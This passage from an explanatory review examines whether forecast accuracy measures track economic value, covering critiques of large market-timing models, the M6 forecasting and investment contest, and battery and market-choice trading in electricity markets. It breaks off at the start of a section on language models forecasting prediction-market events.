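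The model forecasts by averaging the returns that followed past months when conditions resembled the present. This would be sensible with decades of data, but in a 12-month window the most similar month is nearly always one of the most recent, because dividend yields and interest rates change slowly. The forecast then gives most weight to the latest returns, so the strategy is a form of momentum trading, or buying after the market has risen. When the predictors are volatile, no past month looks much like the present, so the weights and the trader's positions shrink.

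Nagel built a simple rule with these two properties. It averages the last 12 monthly returns, with weights that decline from 12/78 for the latest month to 1/78 for the oldest, and divides the result by the average variance of the predictors. Its information ratio was 0.39, against 0.26 for the 12,000-feature model in his version of the test. After he controlled for the returns of the market and the simple rule, about a third of the large model's unexplained return remained, and it was no longer statistically significant.

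He then checked whether the model responds to the pattern in the data. He added artificial noise to the market's returns so that falls tended to follow rises. A method that failed to detect this pattern would have earned about nothing. The large model kept buying after rises and had an information ratio of −0.19, though this loss was only borderline significant. In a second test he randomly reversed the monthly surprises in each predictor, which destroyed most of the information about future returns but kept the predictors as slow-moving and as volatile as before. The information ratio fell only from 0.26 to 0.23.

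The second test addresses an argument Kelly and colleagues had already made. They recognised that with slow-moving predictors the model would behave like a momentum strategy, but found that the most important predictors were fast-moving: the last month's market return and two measures of bond returns. If the profits had come from the information in those predictors, scrambling that information should have removed much of the profit.

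Nagel also calculated how well such a model could do if returns really depended on 12,000 features and the forecaster used the right ones. Twelve observations give information about only 12 of the 12,000 dimensions. The annual Sharpe ratio would be 0.017 with realistic noise and about 0.10 with no noise. Both are far below what Kelly and colleagues found, so the profits must have another source.

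Several other economists criticised the study. According to Nagel, Jonathan Berk objected that no investor could have earned the reported Sharpe ratios, because they are averages over 1,000 sets of random features. Daniel Buncic found that performance stopped improving with model size once he included a constant in the regression and averaged the forecasts before calculating returns. *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* (2025) follows the same procedure but stops at 600 features for 12 months of data, on the grounds that the benefits disappear beyond 50 features per observation.

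Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have "little bearing" on their theory or findings. They answer Buncic by arguing that averaging forecasts from many small models in effect builds a large one. They object that Nagel's momentum rule is not a fair benchmark, because he designed it after seeing their results. They also tested the model on artificial slow-moving predictors, where it failed. Nagel points out that these predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing that he thinks explains the profits.

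The objection to the benchmark is reasonable if the question is whether an investor in 1930 would have thought of Nagel's rule. But it doesn't support the original study's claim that the model found a pattern in the data.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, avoid the objection by using a much older benchmark, the average return over the same 12 months. The original regression had no constant, although the returns it used, which were divided by their volatility, averaged 0.16, with a t-statistic of 5. Kelly and Malamud defend leaving out the constant by saying that the average monthly return is close to zero, at 0.007, but that is the average before dividing by volatility. The features barely change over 12 months, so they can substitute for the missing constant, and the forecast then partly reproduces the recent average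 return.

When Guo and colleagues included a constant, the large model's R² against the 12-month average was zero to two decimal places. Its trading returns had a correlation of 0.97 with those from using the average alone, and the Sharpe ratios were 0.45 for the model and 0.43 for the average. When they left out the constant and subtracted the mean from each feature, so that the features could no longer replace the constant, the Sharpe ratio fell from 0.46 to 0.12. They also matched returns with blocks of predictors from random other periods, and about two thirds of these scrambled versions had a higher Sharpe ratio than the model with the real predictors.

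Their case is weaker against the original version, which has no constant. The returns from that version had a correlation of only 0.50 with those from the 12-month average. After allowing for the market and that average, its remaining return had a t-statistic of 1.81, just short of significance at the usual 5% level. Nagel's rule explains more of the original model's profit, though it has the disadvantage of being designed to do so. Guo and colleagues' proof that the large model shrinks towards the average assumes that the predictors have no value, so it can't show that they have none.

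A forecast with a negative R² can still be profitable, and none of these critics shows otherwise. The linear model with an R² of −3.8% is a real example, but its profits came from a simple source, as its returns had a correlation of 0.98 with those from the 12-month average. The evidence does not support the claim that large models discovered how to time the market from a year of data.

It also doesn't offer much to an investor today. From 1975 to 2020, the Sharpe ratio was 0.39 for the original version of the large model, 0.35 for the 12-month average and 0.56 for holding the market. Welch and Goyal should not have inferred a lack of profit from a negative R² alone, but their practical advice has held up well for these predictors. Other methods may do better. Guo and colleagues cite work in which averages of many simple forecasts beat the historical average.

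### Errors weighted by risk

MSE can also mislead investors who choose among several assets, as most do. Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke, in the *Journal of Forecasting*, derive a risk-adjusted error measure for forecasts of many returns at once. It reduces to the root mean squared error only under quite restrictive assumptions. They report that accuracy measures based on MSE often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of portfolios built from the forecasts. Using simulations and real data, they examine how much each simplifying assumption weakens the link between measured accuracy and the Sharpe ratio an investor gives up.

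The mean-variance investor's problem shows why correlation matters. Suppose she can hold two funds with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, and her forecasts of their expected returns are wrong by $e_1$ and $e_2$. Compared with knowing the true expected returns, she loses

$$\frac{1}{2\gamma\sigma^2}\cdot\frac{e_1^2 - 2\rho\,e_1e_2 + e_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If the two funds are uncorrelated, the investor's loss from forecast errors is proportional to the squared error, so MSE ranks forecasters correctly. It does not if their correlation is 0.9. A forecaster who is one point too high on both funds then has the same MSE as one who is a point too high on one and a point too low on the other, but the second forecaster's errors cost the investor 19 times as much. Funds that move together look like near substitutes, so she responds to a difference in their forecasts by buying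 a lot of one and selling a lot of the other. An error that raises both forecasts only makes her hold somewhat too much of each.

An analyst has to estimate the variances and correlations before using a score like this, and the result can be sensitive to those estimates. If the true correlation is 0.95 rather than 0.9, the penalty for errors in opposite directions doubles.

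## The M6 contest: forecasts and investments scored side by side

Most of the evidence on currencies and stocks comes from tests of models on past data. In the M6 contest, which ran from March 2022 to February 2023, teams had to commit to forecasts and investments before anyone knew the outcomes. It was the sixth of forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis's competitions and the first to score decisions as well as forecasts. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Announcing the M6 Forecasting Competition* (2022), a key measure would be how well teams turned their forecasts into profitable decisions.

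Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, who ran the contest and describe it in *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023), chose 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares and usually follow an index. Every four weeks, for twelve rounds, each team gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in each fifth of the 100, from lowest to highest. Separately, it submitted a position in each asset, either long (to profit from a rise) or short (to profit from a fall). The positions had to use between 25% and 100% of the team's money.

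The rules did not tie teams' investment positions to their forecasts. The $300,000 in prizes went to the best forecasters, the best investors and the teams with the best average of the two ranks.

The full-year ranking included 163 teams. A team that sent in nothing new kept its old forecasts and positions. Only 26 teams made a new submission every time, and 39 never changed their first one.

### The ranked probability score

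The forecasts were probabilities for five ordered categories, and the ranked probability score (RPS) extends the Brier score to this case. Let $F_j$ be the probability a team gave to an asset finishing in fifth $j$ or lower, counting from the bottom, and let $O_j$ be 1 if it did and 0 if it did not. Then

$$\text{RPS} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5}(F_j - O_j)^2$$

Each term of the RPS is the Brier score for a yes/no question, such as whether the asset will finish in the bottom two fifths, so the RPS is a proper score. Lower scores are better.

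Suppose a team gives each fifth a 20% probability, so $F_j$ is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. If the asset finishes in the top fifth, only $O_5$ is 1 and the score is (0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64)/5 = 0.24. If it finishes in the middle fifth, the score is 0.08. The average over all 100 assets is always 0.16, because each fifth contains 20 of them. Makridakis and colleagues used this equal-probability forecast as the benchmark.

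### The information ratio

The contest scored investments with a version of the information ratio (IR), the total return over the period divided by the standard deviation of daily returns. A portfolio that returns 2% over 20 trading days with a daily standard deviation of 0.5% has a ratio of 4. Another that returns 3% over the same period with a standard deviation of 1% has a ratio of 3, so it ranks lower even though it earned more. As with the Sharpe ratio, doubling every position barely changes the ratio.

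The IRs look large next to typical Sharpe ratios. Makridakis and colleagues describe them as annualised, but Schneider, Rankin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking M6 Competitors*, point out that the formula does not annualise the standard deviation. Over the contest's 238 trading days, dividing an IR by 15 gives roughly the annual Sharpe ratio. The investment benchmark, which held 1% of its money in each asset, returned 0.5% over the year and had an IR of 0.453, or a Sharpe ratio of about 0.03.

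### How the teams did

Of the 163 teams, 38 beat the forecasting benchmark, 47 beat the investment benchmark and 11 beat both. If success at one were unrelated to success at the other, we would expect 38 × 47/163, or about 11 teams, to beat both.

The average RPS was 0.179, worse than the benchmark of giving each quintile a 20% chance. Even the 38 forecasters who beat the benchmark were overconfident, since outcomes they gave more than a 30% chance happened less often than they predicted. The best team scored 0.1565, only about 2% better than the benchmark.

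The correlation between the two scores was 0.04 among the 138 teams that submitted their own forecasts. Makridakis and colleagues found some association among the top teams, apparently the 23% that beat the forecasting benchmark, with an R² of 0.099 between forecasting and investment ranks. That is a correlation of about 0.3, which could be chance with 38 teams.

They also report a correlation of 0.7 among the top fifth of teams by average rank, but this is hard to interpret because a team that did badly on one score could get into that group only by doing well on the other, which distorts the correlation. Among the teams with the best forecasts, the correlation was zero or negative.

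### Forecasts of size without direction

A team could do well on the RPS without knowing which assets would do better than others. Suppose two forecasters, Gauge and Vane, each divide the 100 assets into two halves. Gauge knows which half swings more, but not in which direction. Vane has a faint idea which half will do better. The table gives their probabilities for each fifth, from bottom to top, which we assume are correct.

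| Forecaster | One half of the assets | The other half | Expected RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 20, 20, 20, 20, 20% | 0.1600 |
| Gauge | 30, 15, 10, 15, 30% | 10, 25, 30, 25, 10% | 0.1550 |
| Vane | 18, 19, 20, 21, 22% | 22, 21, 20, 19, 18% | 0.1595 |

Gauge would have won the forecasting prize, while Vane would barely have beaten the benchmark. But if the average returns in the fifths are −8%, −3%, 0%, 3% and 8%, a customer of Vane who buys the first half and shorts the second can expect to earn 0.38% every four weeks, or about 5% a year before costs. Gauge's customer can't expect to earn anything from choosing between the halves, because both have an expected return of zero. Gauge's forecasts would help only to control risk.

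Two of the most successful entrants had forecasts like Gauge's. *Designing Time-Series Models With Hypernetworks & Adversarial Portfolios* (Staněk, 2024) explains how Staněk came fourth in forecasting and won the combined prize. His good RPS came entirely from predicting volatility. When his model gave an asset a higher chance of finishing in the top fifth, it usually also gave it a higher chance of finishing in the bottom fifth. He tried several ways of turning these forecasts into portfolios, but none passed his tests on past data.

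Vilar (2024), in *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend*, came eighth in forecasting, with an RPS of 0.1573, and fifth overall. He averaged how often each asset, and each of the two asset types, had landed in each fifth of the return ranking in the past. Much of his gain came from stocks landing in the top and bottom fifths more often than funds do. He calls such improvements "largely non-actionable".

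### Turning the forecasts into portfolios

Makridakis and colleagues suspected that many teams had not used their own forecasts when they invested. To check, they worked out which forecasts would have made each submitted portfolio the best choice and compared them with the forecasts the team had given. The average correlation was 0.32, so the portfolios reflected the forecasts only loosely.

They then built portfolios from the forecasts themselves. For each asset, they calculated the expected fifth, from 1 to 5, and standardised it across the 100 assets. They multiplied this score by the asset's expected volatility and by 0.1, an assumed correlation between forecasts and returns that kept the predicted returns small. They then used a model of how the assets move together to choose the positions with the best predicted return for their risk, while trying to take at least as much risk as the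 team had.

The table groups the submissions by how well their expected fifths matched the ranking of actual returns. The figures are medians on an annual scale.

| Correlation of forecasts with returns | Team's return | Model portfolio's return | Team's IR | Model portfolio's IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.24 | −12.4% | −20.9% | −1.4 | −2.8 |
| −0.08 | −5.2% | −7.9% | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| 0.00 | 2.5% | −0.1% | 0.5 | −0.1 |
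| 0.08 | 4.7% | 8.3% | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 0.22 | 16.5% | 25.4% | 2.5 | 4.3 |

With good forecasts, the model portfolios did better than the teams' own, and with bad forecasts they did worse. The teams' own returns also rose steadily with the correlation, so a disconnect between teams' forecasts and their investments can't fully explain why RPS and IR were unrelated. The correlation in the first column measures accuracy using only the order in which a forecaster ranks the assets. It would be about 0.07 for Vane, and Gauge would have no ranking to score because he expects every asset to finish in the middle on average.

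The exercise doesn't show that teams could have earned the returns in the bottom row, because Makridakis and colleagues sorted the submissions after the returns were known. No team could tell in advance which group it would be in. The five correlations average almost exactly zero, which suggests that the teams as a whole had no skill at ranking assets.

Rebuilding the portfolios of the ten best forecasters by RPS had modest results. It raised their average IR from 0.23 to 0.87 on the annual scale, but the median only from 0.37 to 0.50. The ten best investors had an average IR of 2.05, while portfolios built from their own forecasts would have averaged 0.65, so their returns came mostly from something other than the forecasts they submitted.

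### A year of luck

A Sharpe ratio measured over one year has a standard error of about 1. The teams' information ratios had a standard deviation of 9.8, or about 0.65 when converted to Sharpe ratios. Even large differences between teams could therefore be luck, and one year is far too short to tell.

Staněk (2024), in *M6 Investment Challenge*, tested whether all the teams could have had the same expected Sharpe ratio. With so many teams and so little data, the standard test always rejected equality in simulations where the teams were equal. After he corrected for this, the p-value was 0.926, so the results gave no sign of differences in skill. He also simulated teams that picked their positions at random. The top 1% of them had an IR of about 30 or more, compared with about 26 for the top 1% of real teams.

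Schneider and colleagues tried to pick skilled teams by putting equal amounts each month into the ten teams with the highest returns in the previous month. This turned $100 into $87.46 by the end of the contest, while following the ten worst teams turned it into $106.95. One likely reason is that the market kept changing direction. The benchmark fell 7.3% in the eighth period and rose 11.0% in the ninth, so a team that shorted everything in both periods would have gone from one of the best to one of the worst. The result comes from a single year, so it doesn't justify following the worst teams.

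### Playing for rank

The prizes also gave teams a reason to ignore their forecasts. A team that came 30th won no more than one that came last, so a team far behind had little to lose from a big gamble. Because about three quarters of all positions were long, a team could make its results differ from its rivals' by going short, or protect a lead by going long as most of them did.

Staněk worked out the best strategy of this kind for a team whose only goal was to come first. He then simulated the contest 100,000 times against 162 teams that chose their positions at random, with a slight preference for buying.

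| Strategy | Expected IR | Chance of first place | Chance of top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random positions | 2.96 | 0.6% | 12.3% |
| Equal long positions in all assets | 6.37 | 0.1% | 7.9% |
| Some real ability to predict returns | 11.76 | 1.5% | 26.9% |
| Positions chosen to finish first | −6.78 | 1.9% | 12.6% |

The strategy that aimed for first place had the best chance of winning, even though it lost money on average and often finished near the bottom. Buying equal amounts of everything was a much better investment than choosing at random, but it was less likely to win because it seldom produced an extreme result.

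The actual positions fit this pattern. In the published version, *M6 investment challenge* (2025), Staněk reports that teams that shorted more than their rivals had over eight times the chance of a top rank. In the earlier version, teams with fewer long positions than the median team took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarterly rankings and the full-year ranking. Teams with many short positions were also common at the bottom of the rankings, so shorting seems to have made results more extreme rather than better. These results don't prove that teams shorted to win prizes, although some described adjusting their risk to their place in the rankings.

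Staněk did this himself, taking equal-sized positions in all 100 assets and changing only whether they were long or short. He started with everything long. In the fifth to seventh periods, he shorted ten assets that his forecasts ranked poorly, but these shorts did no better than a random choice would have. As his rank slipped, he shorted all 100 assets in the eighth period, when the market happened to fall 7.3%, then went long on everything again in time for the 11.0% rise. He finished sixth in the investment ranking, which he attributed mostly to chance.

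### Choosing positions without forecasting returns

One response to the weak link between forecasting and investment results is to skip the forecast. Huang, Newton and colleagues (2024), in *Single-stage portfolio optimization with automated machine learning for M6*, chose portfolio weights directly from past data instead of first estimating returns and risks. They treated the choice of weights as a penalised regression and automated the selection of the model and its settings. On the M6 data, the method returned 9.5% with an IR of 5.045. The teams' average IR was −3.421, and the benchmark's was 0.453.

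Comparing the method with the average team makes it look better than it should, because many teams did badly and some never updated their positions. At least 16 teams had a higher IR in the live contest. An IR of 5.045 is equivalent to a Sharpe ratio of about 0.34, which is well within one standard error of zero. The return and the ratio together imply a daily standard deviation of about 1.8%, so the method was about 50% more volatile than the benchmark of holding everything, which had a daily standard deviation of 1.2%.

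The live teams had to choose their methods before they knew how the year would turn out. A test on past data can show that a method would have made money under the contest's rules that year, but not that the researchers would have chosen it without knowing the outcome. For a fair comparison with the teams, Huang and colleagues would have to fix the method now and run it on future returns.

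## Electricity prices: choosing a market and timing a battery

The M6 teams could ignore their own forecasts when they invested. A company that owns a wind farm or a battery chooses only which market to sell in or when to store and release electricity, which makes it easier to see when a more accurate forecast earns more money.

Companies in much of Europe trade electricity in two main markets. The day-ahead market is an auction around noon that sets a price for each hour of the next day. The intraday market opens that afternoon and runs until shortly before delivery, so companies can adjust when the weather or demand changes. Prices can fall below zero, and brief spikes can reach a hundred times the usual level.

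Better forecasts save money in this industry. The 2022 review by Maciejowska and colleagues cites an estimate that a utility with peak demand of 5 gigawatts saves about $1.5 million a year if its day-ahead demand forecasts improve by 1%, and twice that if its price forecasts improve too. But choosing a market depends only on the sign of a price difference, and timing a battery depends mostly on how the hours rank by price.

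### Which market to sell in

Suppose a wind farm will produce 10 megawatt-hours (MWh) in one hour. If its owner expects €60 per MWh day-ahead and €65 intraday, she waits to sell the electricity in the intraday market. This earns her less than selling day-ahead only if the spread, the intraday price minus the day-ahead price, turns out negative. Her loss per MWh is the threshold loss at zero, with the spread as the outcome.

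An error that affects both price forecasts equally does her no harm. If the errors have standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the error in the predicted spread is

$$\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

If two price forecasts each have an error of €10 and those errors have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the forecast spread is about €4.5. With uncorrelated errors of €5, the spread error is about €7.1, so the more accurate pair of forecasts is worse for choosing where to sell.

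Kath and Ziel (2018), in *The value of forecasts*, tested a similar choice in Germany, where companies can trade electricity for each quarter of an hour. They compared an auction held the afternoon before delivery with continuous intraday trading, over about 57,700 quarter-hours from October 2016 to May 2018. They forecast prices with a regression on past prices and on forecasts of demand, wind and solar power, using a penalty that shrinks or removes unhelpful inputs. Using the price from an earlier Austrian auction as the forecast gave an RMSE of 7.85 for the German auction and 12.81 for continuous trading. The regression reduced these to 6.12 and 11.58.

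The trading rule was to sell in the market with the higher forecast price and buy in the one with the lower.

| Strategy | Average price per MWh |
|---|---|
| Always use the auction | €34.66 |
| Always use continuous trading | €34.81 |
| Sell where the forecast is higher | €35.11 |
| Buy where the forecast is lower | €34.36 |
| Sell with perfect foresight | €38.73 |
| Buy with perfect foresight | €30.74 |

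A seller and a buyer each gained €0.30 to €0.45 per MWh compared with always using one market. Kath and Ziel put the gain at €0.70 to €0.78, but that is roughly the gap between the selling and buying prices, so it combines a seller's gain with a buyer's.

Choosing a market by forecast captured only about 9% of the gain that perfect foresight would have earned over splitting sales evenly between the two markets. By the formula used for the euro-dollar forecasts, the correct calls covered about 55% of the total price difference. One reason the gain was so small is that the two prices differed by only €8 on average, while the typical error in the predicted difference would have been about €13 if the errors in the two forecasts were unrelated. The errors were probably somewhat related, which would make the typical error smaller.

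The hit rate was above 50% for most quarter-hours, but most did not pass the Pesaran–Timmermann test. The gains came mainly from nights and evenings and were close to zero or negative from about 8 a.m. to 7 p.m. Kath and Ziel also assumed that a trader's own orders would not move the price. That is reasonable for a small seller but not for a large one, because the quarter-hour auction handled only 5.2 terawatt-hours in 2017, compared with 233 in the main day-ahead auction.

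Forecasters can also predict the spread itself. In 2019, Maciejowska, Nitka and Weron did this for a small renewable producer deciding how much to sell day-ahead, using German and Polish data. Their models could predict the sign of the spread, but the share of correct signs ignores the spread's size, and a higher share did not always bring more money.

### Which hours to charge and discharge

A battery owner buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. Suppose a battery can hold 2 MWh, starts half full and must end half full, so its owner can either buy first or sell first. Over four hours she buys 1 MWh in the hour with the lowest forecast price and sells 1 MWh in the hour with the highest. She doesn't trade if the predicted gain is smaller than the cost of wear on the battery. The table shows what she would earn using each of three forecasts.

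| | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Average absolute error | Profit | Profit if wear costs €20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual price | €50 | €40 | €80 | €60 | | | |
| High | €80 | €70 | €110 | €90 | €30 | €40 | €20 |
| Swapped | €50 | €80 | €40 | €60 | €20 | −€40 | −€60 |
| Muted | €57 | €56 | €59 | €58 | €11.50 | €40 | €0 |

High is €30 too high in every hour but has the prices in the right order, so the owner earns the full profit. Swapped is exactly right in two of the four hours and has a smaller average error and a smaller MSE (800 against 900). But it reverses the best and worst hours to sell, so the owner sells at €40 and buys back at €80. Even if the battery started empty and the owner had to buy first, the owner would lose €10 with Swapped.

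Muted has by far the smallest error and the right order. An owner who follows it earns the full profit if wear costs nothing, but wouldn't trade if wear costs €20, because the predicted gain is only €3. The size of the predicted spread therefore matters when trading has a cost. Researchers have assumed very different costs. Lipiecki, Maciejowska and Uniejewski (2025) used an operating cost of €23.26 per MWh in slides on a battery study, while the figure in a 2026 study of intraday trading was €4 for wear.

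Energy losses make the price level matter slightly too. If the battery loses 5% when charging and 5% when discharging, the profit per MWh of storage is $0.95P_s - P_b/0.95$, where $P_b$ is the buying price and $P_s$ the selling price. Adding €30 to both prices lowers the predicted profit by about €3, which would change the decision only if the predicted profit was less than that to begin with.

The more hours a battery needs to charge and discharge, the more its owner needs to know about how the hours rank by price. Suppose a forecast swaps the prices of hours 1 and 4 but is otherwise perfect. The owner above still earns €40. If her battery needed two hours to charge and two to discharge, she would earn €30 instead of €50, because she would buy in hour 4 and sell in hour 1.

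### Battery profits and error scores

Maciejowska, Lipiecki and Uniejewski (2025), in *Statistical and economic evaluation of forecasts in electricity markets*, compared 192 day-ahead forecasts by the revenue a battery would have earned from each. Revenue was only weakly related to RMSE and MAE, and more strongly related to measures of how well a forecast matched the shape of the day's prices. One measure they proposed takes the forecast's timing errors for the cheapest hour and the most expensive hour, in hours, and adds them together. It would be 0 for High and 2 for Swapped.

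Serafin and Nitka (2025), in *Data-driven Calibration Sample Selection and Forecast Combination in Electricity Price Forecasting*, found a similar result with a method that selects which past days to learn from. It had the lowest RMSE in nearly every year and market but did not earn the most. In the German data, improvements in RMSE had no visible correlation with improvements in profit per trade or in the Sharpe ratio. The correlation was clearer in Spain and New England, though only the methods with the lowest RMSE earned more than the benchmark there.

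Switching from squared to absolute error would not solve this, because absolute error also ranks Swapped above High. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices*, a 2020 review, recommends absolute error because costs and profits in electricity trading usually rise in proportion to prices. That makes sense for a factory that buys the same amount every hour and wants to know its bill. A battery's profit is also proportional to prices, but the forecast affects that profit only through the choice of hours.

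Another approach is to account for the spread when training the model. Serafin and Weron (2025), in *Loss functions in regression models*, studied this with a battery strategy on German data from 2021 to 2024, including realistic operating costs. They present evidence for a loss function that adds a quadratic penalty to the absolute errors when the predicted spread has the wrong sign. This penalty would apply to Swapped, which predicts that hour 3 will be €40 cheaper than hour 2 when it is €40 more expensive, but not to High.

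Abramova and Bunn (2020), in *Forecasting the Intra-Day Spread Densities of Electricity Prices*, directly forecast the probability distribution of the price spread between each pair of hours in a day. Separate price distributions for each hour are not enough to calculate the distribution of the spread, because prices in different hours move together. A day has 276 pairs of hours, so forecasting every spread takes a lot of computing.

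### A trading test that rewards overstated uncertainty

Many researchers judge probability forecasts of electricity prices by simulating a battery that places limit orders, which go through only if the price is at least as good as the limit. Uniejewski (2024), in *Smoothing Quantile Regression Averaging*, introduced a popular version in which the trader uses the median forecast to choose the cheapest and the most expensive hour. She then uses quantiles of the forecast distribution to set a buying limit somewhat above the median for the cheap hour and a selling limit somewhat below the median for the expensive one. On German and Spanish data from 2017 to 2023, this strategy earned up to 3.5% more on average than a benchmark that used only point forecasts.

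Hirsch and Ziel (April 2026) showed in *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* that such a test can reward a forecaster for overstating her uncertainty. Suppose the prices in the cheap and expensive hours are independent and normally distributed, with means of €50 and €100 and a standard deviation of €10 each. Either both orders go through or neither does. The trader sets her buying limit at the 70th percentile and her selling limit at the 30th.

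| Forecast used to set the limits | Chance that the orders go through | Average profit when they do | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct standard deviation, €10 | 49% | €59.90 | €29.40 |
| Standard deviation twice too large, €20 | 73% | €55.40 | €40.30 |
| No limits | 100% | €50 | €50 |

A forecaster who reports twice the true uncertainty earns 37% more than one who reports it correctly. The wider forecast sets looser limits, so more trades go through, and nearly all of them are profitable because the two hours differ so much in price. In simulations by Hirsch and Ziel, the advantage disappeared when the price gap was small, prices were volatile and the limits were already loose, because loosening them further let through more trades that lost money.

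The table also shows that profit per trade can make a strategy that trades less look better than it is. Maciejowska, Serafin and Uniejewski (2023), in *Probabilistic forecasting with a hybrid Factor-QRA approach*, found that limit orders earned more per MWh than unlimited orders in Germany and Poland, but led to less trading. Trading less can benefit the owner by reducing wear on the battery, but income per MWh alone does not show whether the owner ends up with more money.

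The limit-order test also ignores the tendency of prices to rise and fall together. If the two prices in the example were perfectly correlated, the spread would be €50 every day and the battery could earn it without risk. Yet even with the correct forecast, both orders would go through on only 40% of days, because the buying order would fail on expensive days and the selling order would fail on cheap days. High from the four-hour example could fail the test for the same reason, since its selling limit could easily be above the actual price of €80. The forecast's error in price level would then cost the trader money only because of the way the test works.

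Other studies that used this kind of test are therefore harder to interpret. Nitka and Weron (2023), in *Combining predictive distributions of electricity prices*, found that a method of combining German price forecasts gave better probability scores than simple averaging, but not higher profits. This could mean that the extra accuracy had no value, or that the test did not reward it. Serafin and Uniejewski (2024), in *Ranking probabilistic forecasting models with different loss functions*, got the highest profit per trade by choosing models whose quantiles were right as often as they should be in the hours traded. That is a sensible way to do well in this test, since the test uses only those quantiles.

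Hirsch and Ziel also tested a battery that trades without limits, using German day-ahead prices from the end of 2018 to 2023. They compared seven models, four of which are in the table. CRPS is the continuous ranked probability score. The timing error, proposed by Maciejowska and colleagues, is the total number of hours by which the forecast misses the cheapest and the most expensive hour.

| Model | MAE | CRPS | Timing error, hours | Days below the 10% floor |
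|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random past days | 69.8 | 56.3 | 11.1 | 7% |
| Same day last week | 34.5 | 29.2 | 10.5 | 43% |
| Linear model with resampled errors | 16.2 | 13.5 | 6.3 | 32% |
| Full distribution model | 14.7 | 10.8 | 5.3 | 19% |

All three error measures rank these models in the same order. The full distribution model and its variants scored best, and they also earned the most when the owner simply maximised expected profit.

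This changed when the owner wanted to avoid bad days and chose trades to maximize average revenue on the worst 10% or 25% of days. Trades based on the linear model then earned the most, but they did so because the model understated the risk. The last column of the table shows how often a one-hour battery's revenue fell below a floor that it should have fallen below on only 10% of days, according to the model. For the linear model, this happened on 32% of days. Total profit is the wrong measure for a cautious owner, because she would have earned more by taking more risk than she had agreed to.

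The model that draws on random past days gave cautious owners surprisingly high Sharpe ratios, despite its very large errors. It led them to trade so cautiously that their profits were small but steady.

### When forecast error does track profit

Hirsch, Schaurecker and Wozabal (2026), in *Improving Algorithmic Trading for BESS on Intraday Electricity Markets*, found that larger forecast errors went with lower daily profits. They simulated batteries trading in the German continuous intraday market in 2023 and 2024, using every order placed on the exchange.

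Hirsch and colleagues started with a common strategy that uses no forecasts. It locks in the most profitable pair of hours at current prices, then switches if a better pair appears. They added forecasts so that the battery could wait for a better price. In their example, the basic strategy buys one hour at €27 and sells another at €63, then gains €1 by switching the sale to a different hour, for a total profit of €37. The forecast suggests that the price in the new hour will rise, so the forecast-based strategy buys at €27 and waits to sell at €66, for a profit of €39.

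Here the forecast's level matters, because the trader compares it with a price already on offer. If a forecast is €30 too high in every hour, she will wait for selling prices that never come and may have to correct her position at a loss just before delivery. In a day-ahead auction, the battery owner in the four-hour example compared one forecast with another, so the €30 error cancelled out.

In the main test, forecasts raised profits by up to 27% for batteries that take two hours to charge and up to 42% for those that take four hours. One-hour batteries did worse with forecasts than without. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that longer batteries do better because they spread their trades over more hours, so one bad forecast does less damage. Profits also tended to be lower when forecasts changed a lot from hour to hour, since reversing a trade costs money. A forecast based on day-ahead prices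 was very stable but had large errors, so a trader has to consider both stability and accuracy.

These results don't contradict the weak links that Maciejowska and colleagues and Serafin and Nitka found in the day-ahead market. Besides the difference in how traders used the forecasts, the studies measured different things. The day-ahead studies compared average errors and profits across models over long periods, while Hirsch and colleagues looked at daily profits. A strong daily link does not guarantee that the model with the smallest average error will earn the most, as this example shows:

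| | Error, day 1 | Profit, day 1 | Error, day 2 | Profit, day 2 | Average error | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | €10 | €50 | €20 | €30 | €15 | €80 |
| Model B | €5 | €45 | €15 | €25 | €10 | €70 |

Both models earn less on the day with the larger error, but model B earns less overall despite its smaller average error. Daily correlations can help an owner decide when to trust a model less, but she needs to compare total profits to choose between models.

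The choice of error measure matters more when the candidate models are similar. In the German day-ahead test by Hirsch and Ziel, the worst model's MAE was almost five times the best one's, and the worst models were also poor at finding the cheapest and most expensive hours, so almost any score would have rejected them. When the candidates are versions of one good model, their errors may differ by only a few percent, and a small improvement at hours when the battery never trades can decide which has the lowest RMSE.

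A battery that trades in only two hours a day uses little of the forecast, so the forecast can improve in many hours without helping the battery's owner. A four-hour battery that charges and discharges twice a day uses up to 16 of the 24 hours. Its owner has more reason to trust a score that covers the whole day, though an error that is the same in every hour would still barely affect her in a day-ahead auction.

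## Prediction markets and AI forecasters

A bettor in a prediction market compares a forecast with a public price, whereas a battery owner compares forecast prices with each other. Exchanges such as Kalshi, which US regulators oversee, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain, sell contracts on elections, sports and interest-rate decisions. A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No contract does the reverse. If Yes costs 50 cents, No also costs about 50 cents.

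If the true chance of the event is 60%, a Yes contract is worth 60 cents on average, so buying Yes at 50 cents earns 10 cents on average and buying No at 50 cents loses 10 cents. A bettor who trusts a forecast should buy Yes when the forecast is above the price and No when it is below. The price is her threshold, as the cost of protection was for the fruit grower. When Yes and No each cost 51 cents, she has two thresholds, 49% and 51%, and should stay out if the forecast is between them.

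Her threshold differs from the grower's because it varies by contract, moves with the news, and is itself a forecast made by people with money at stake. An accurate forecast is therefore no use to her unless it contains information that the price does not.

### A closer forecast that loses money

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a continuing test in which language models forecast events listed on Kalshi before they happen. The paper gives an example in which an event's true chance is 60% and its market price is 50 cents. One model forecasts 45% and another 90%.

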